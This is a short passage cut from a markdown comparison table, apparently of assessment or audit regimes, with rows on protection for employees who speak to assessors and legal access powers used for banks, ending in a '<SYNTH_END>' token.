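| Protection for employees who talk to assessors | – | Proposed | – | – | – |
| Access by law | Used (banks) | Used (banks) | – | – | Used (banks) |
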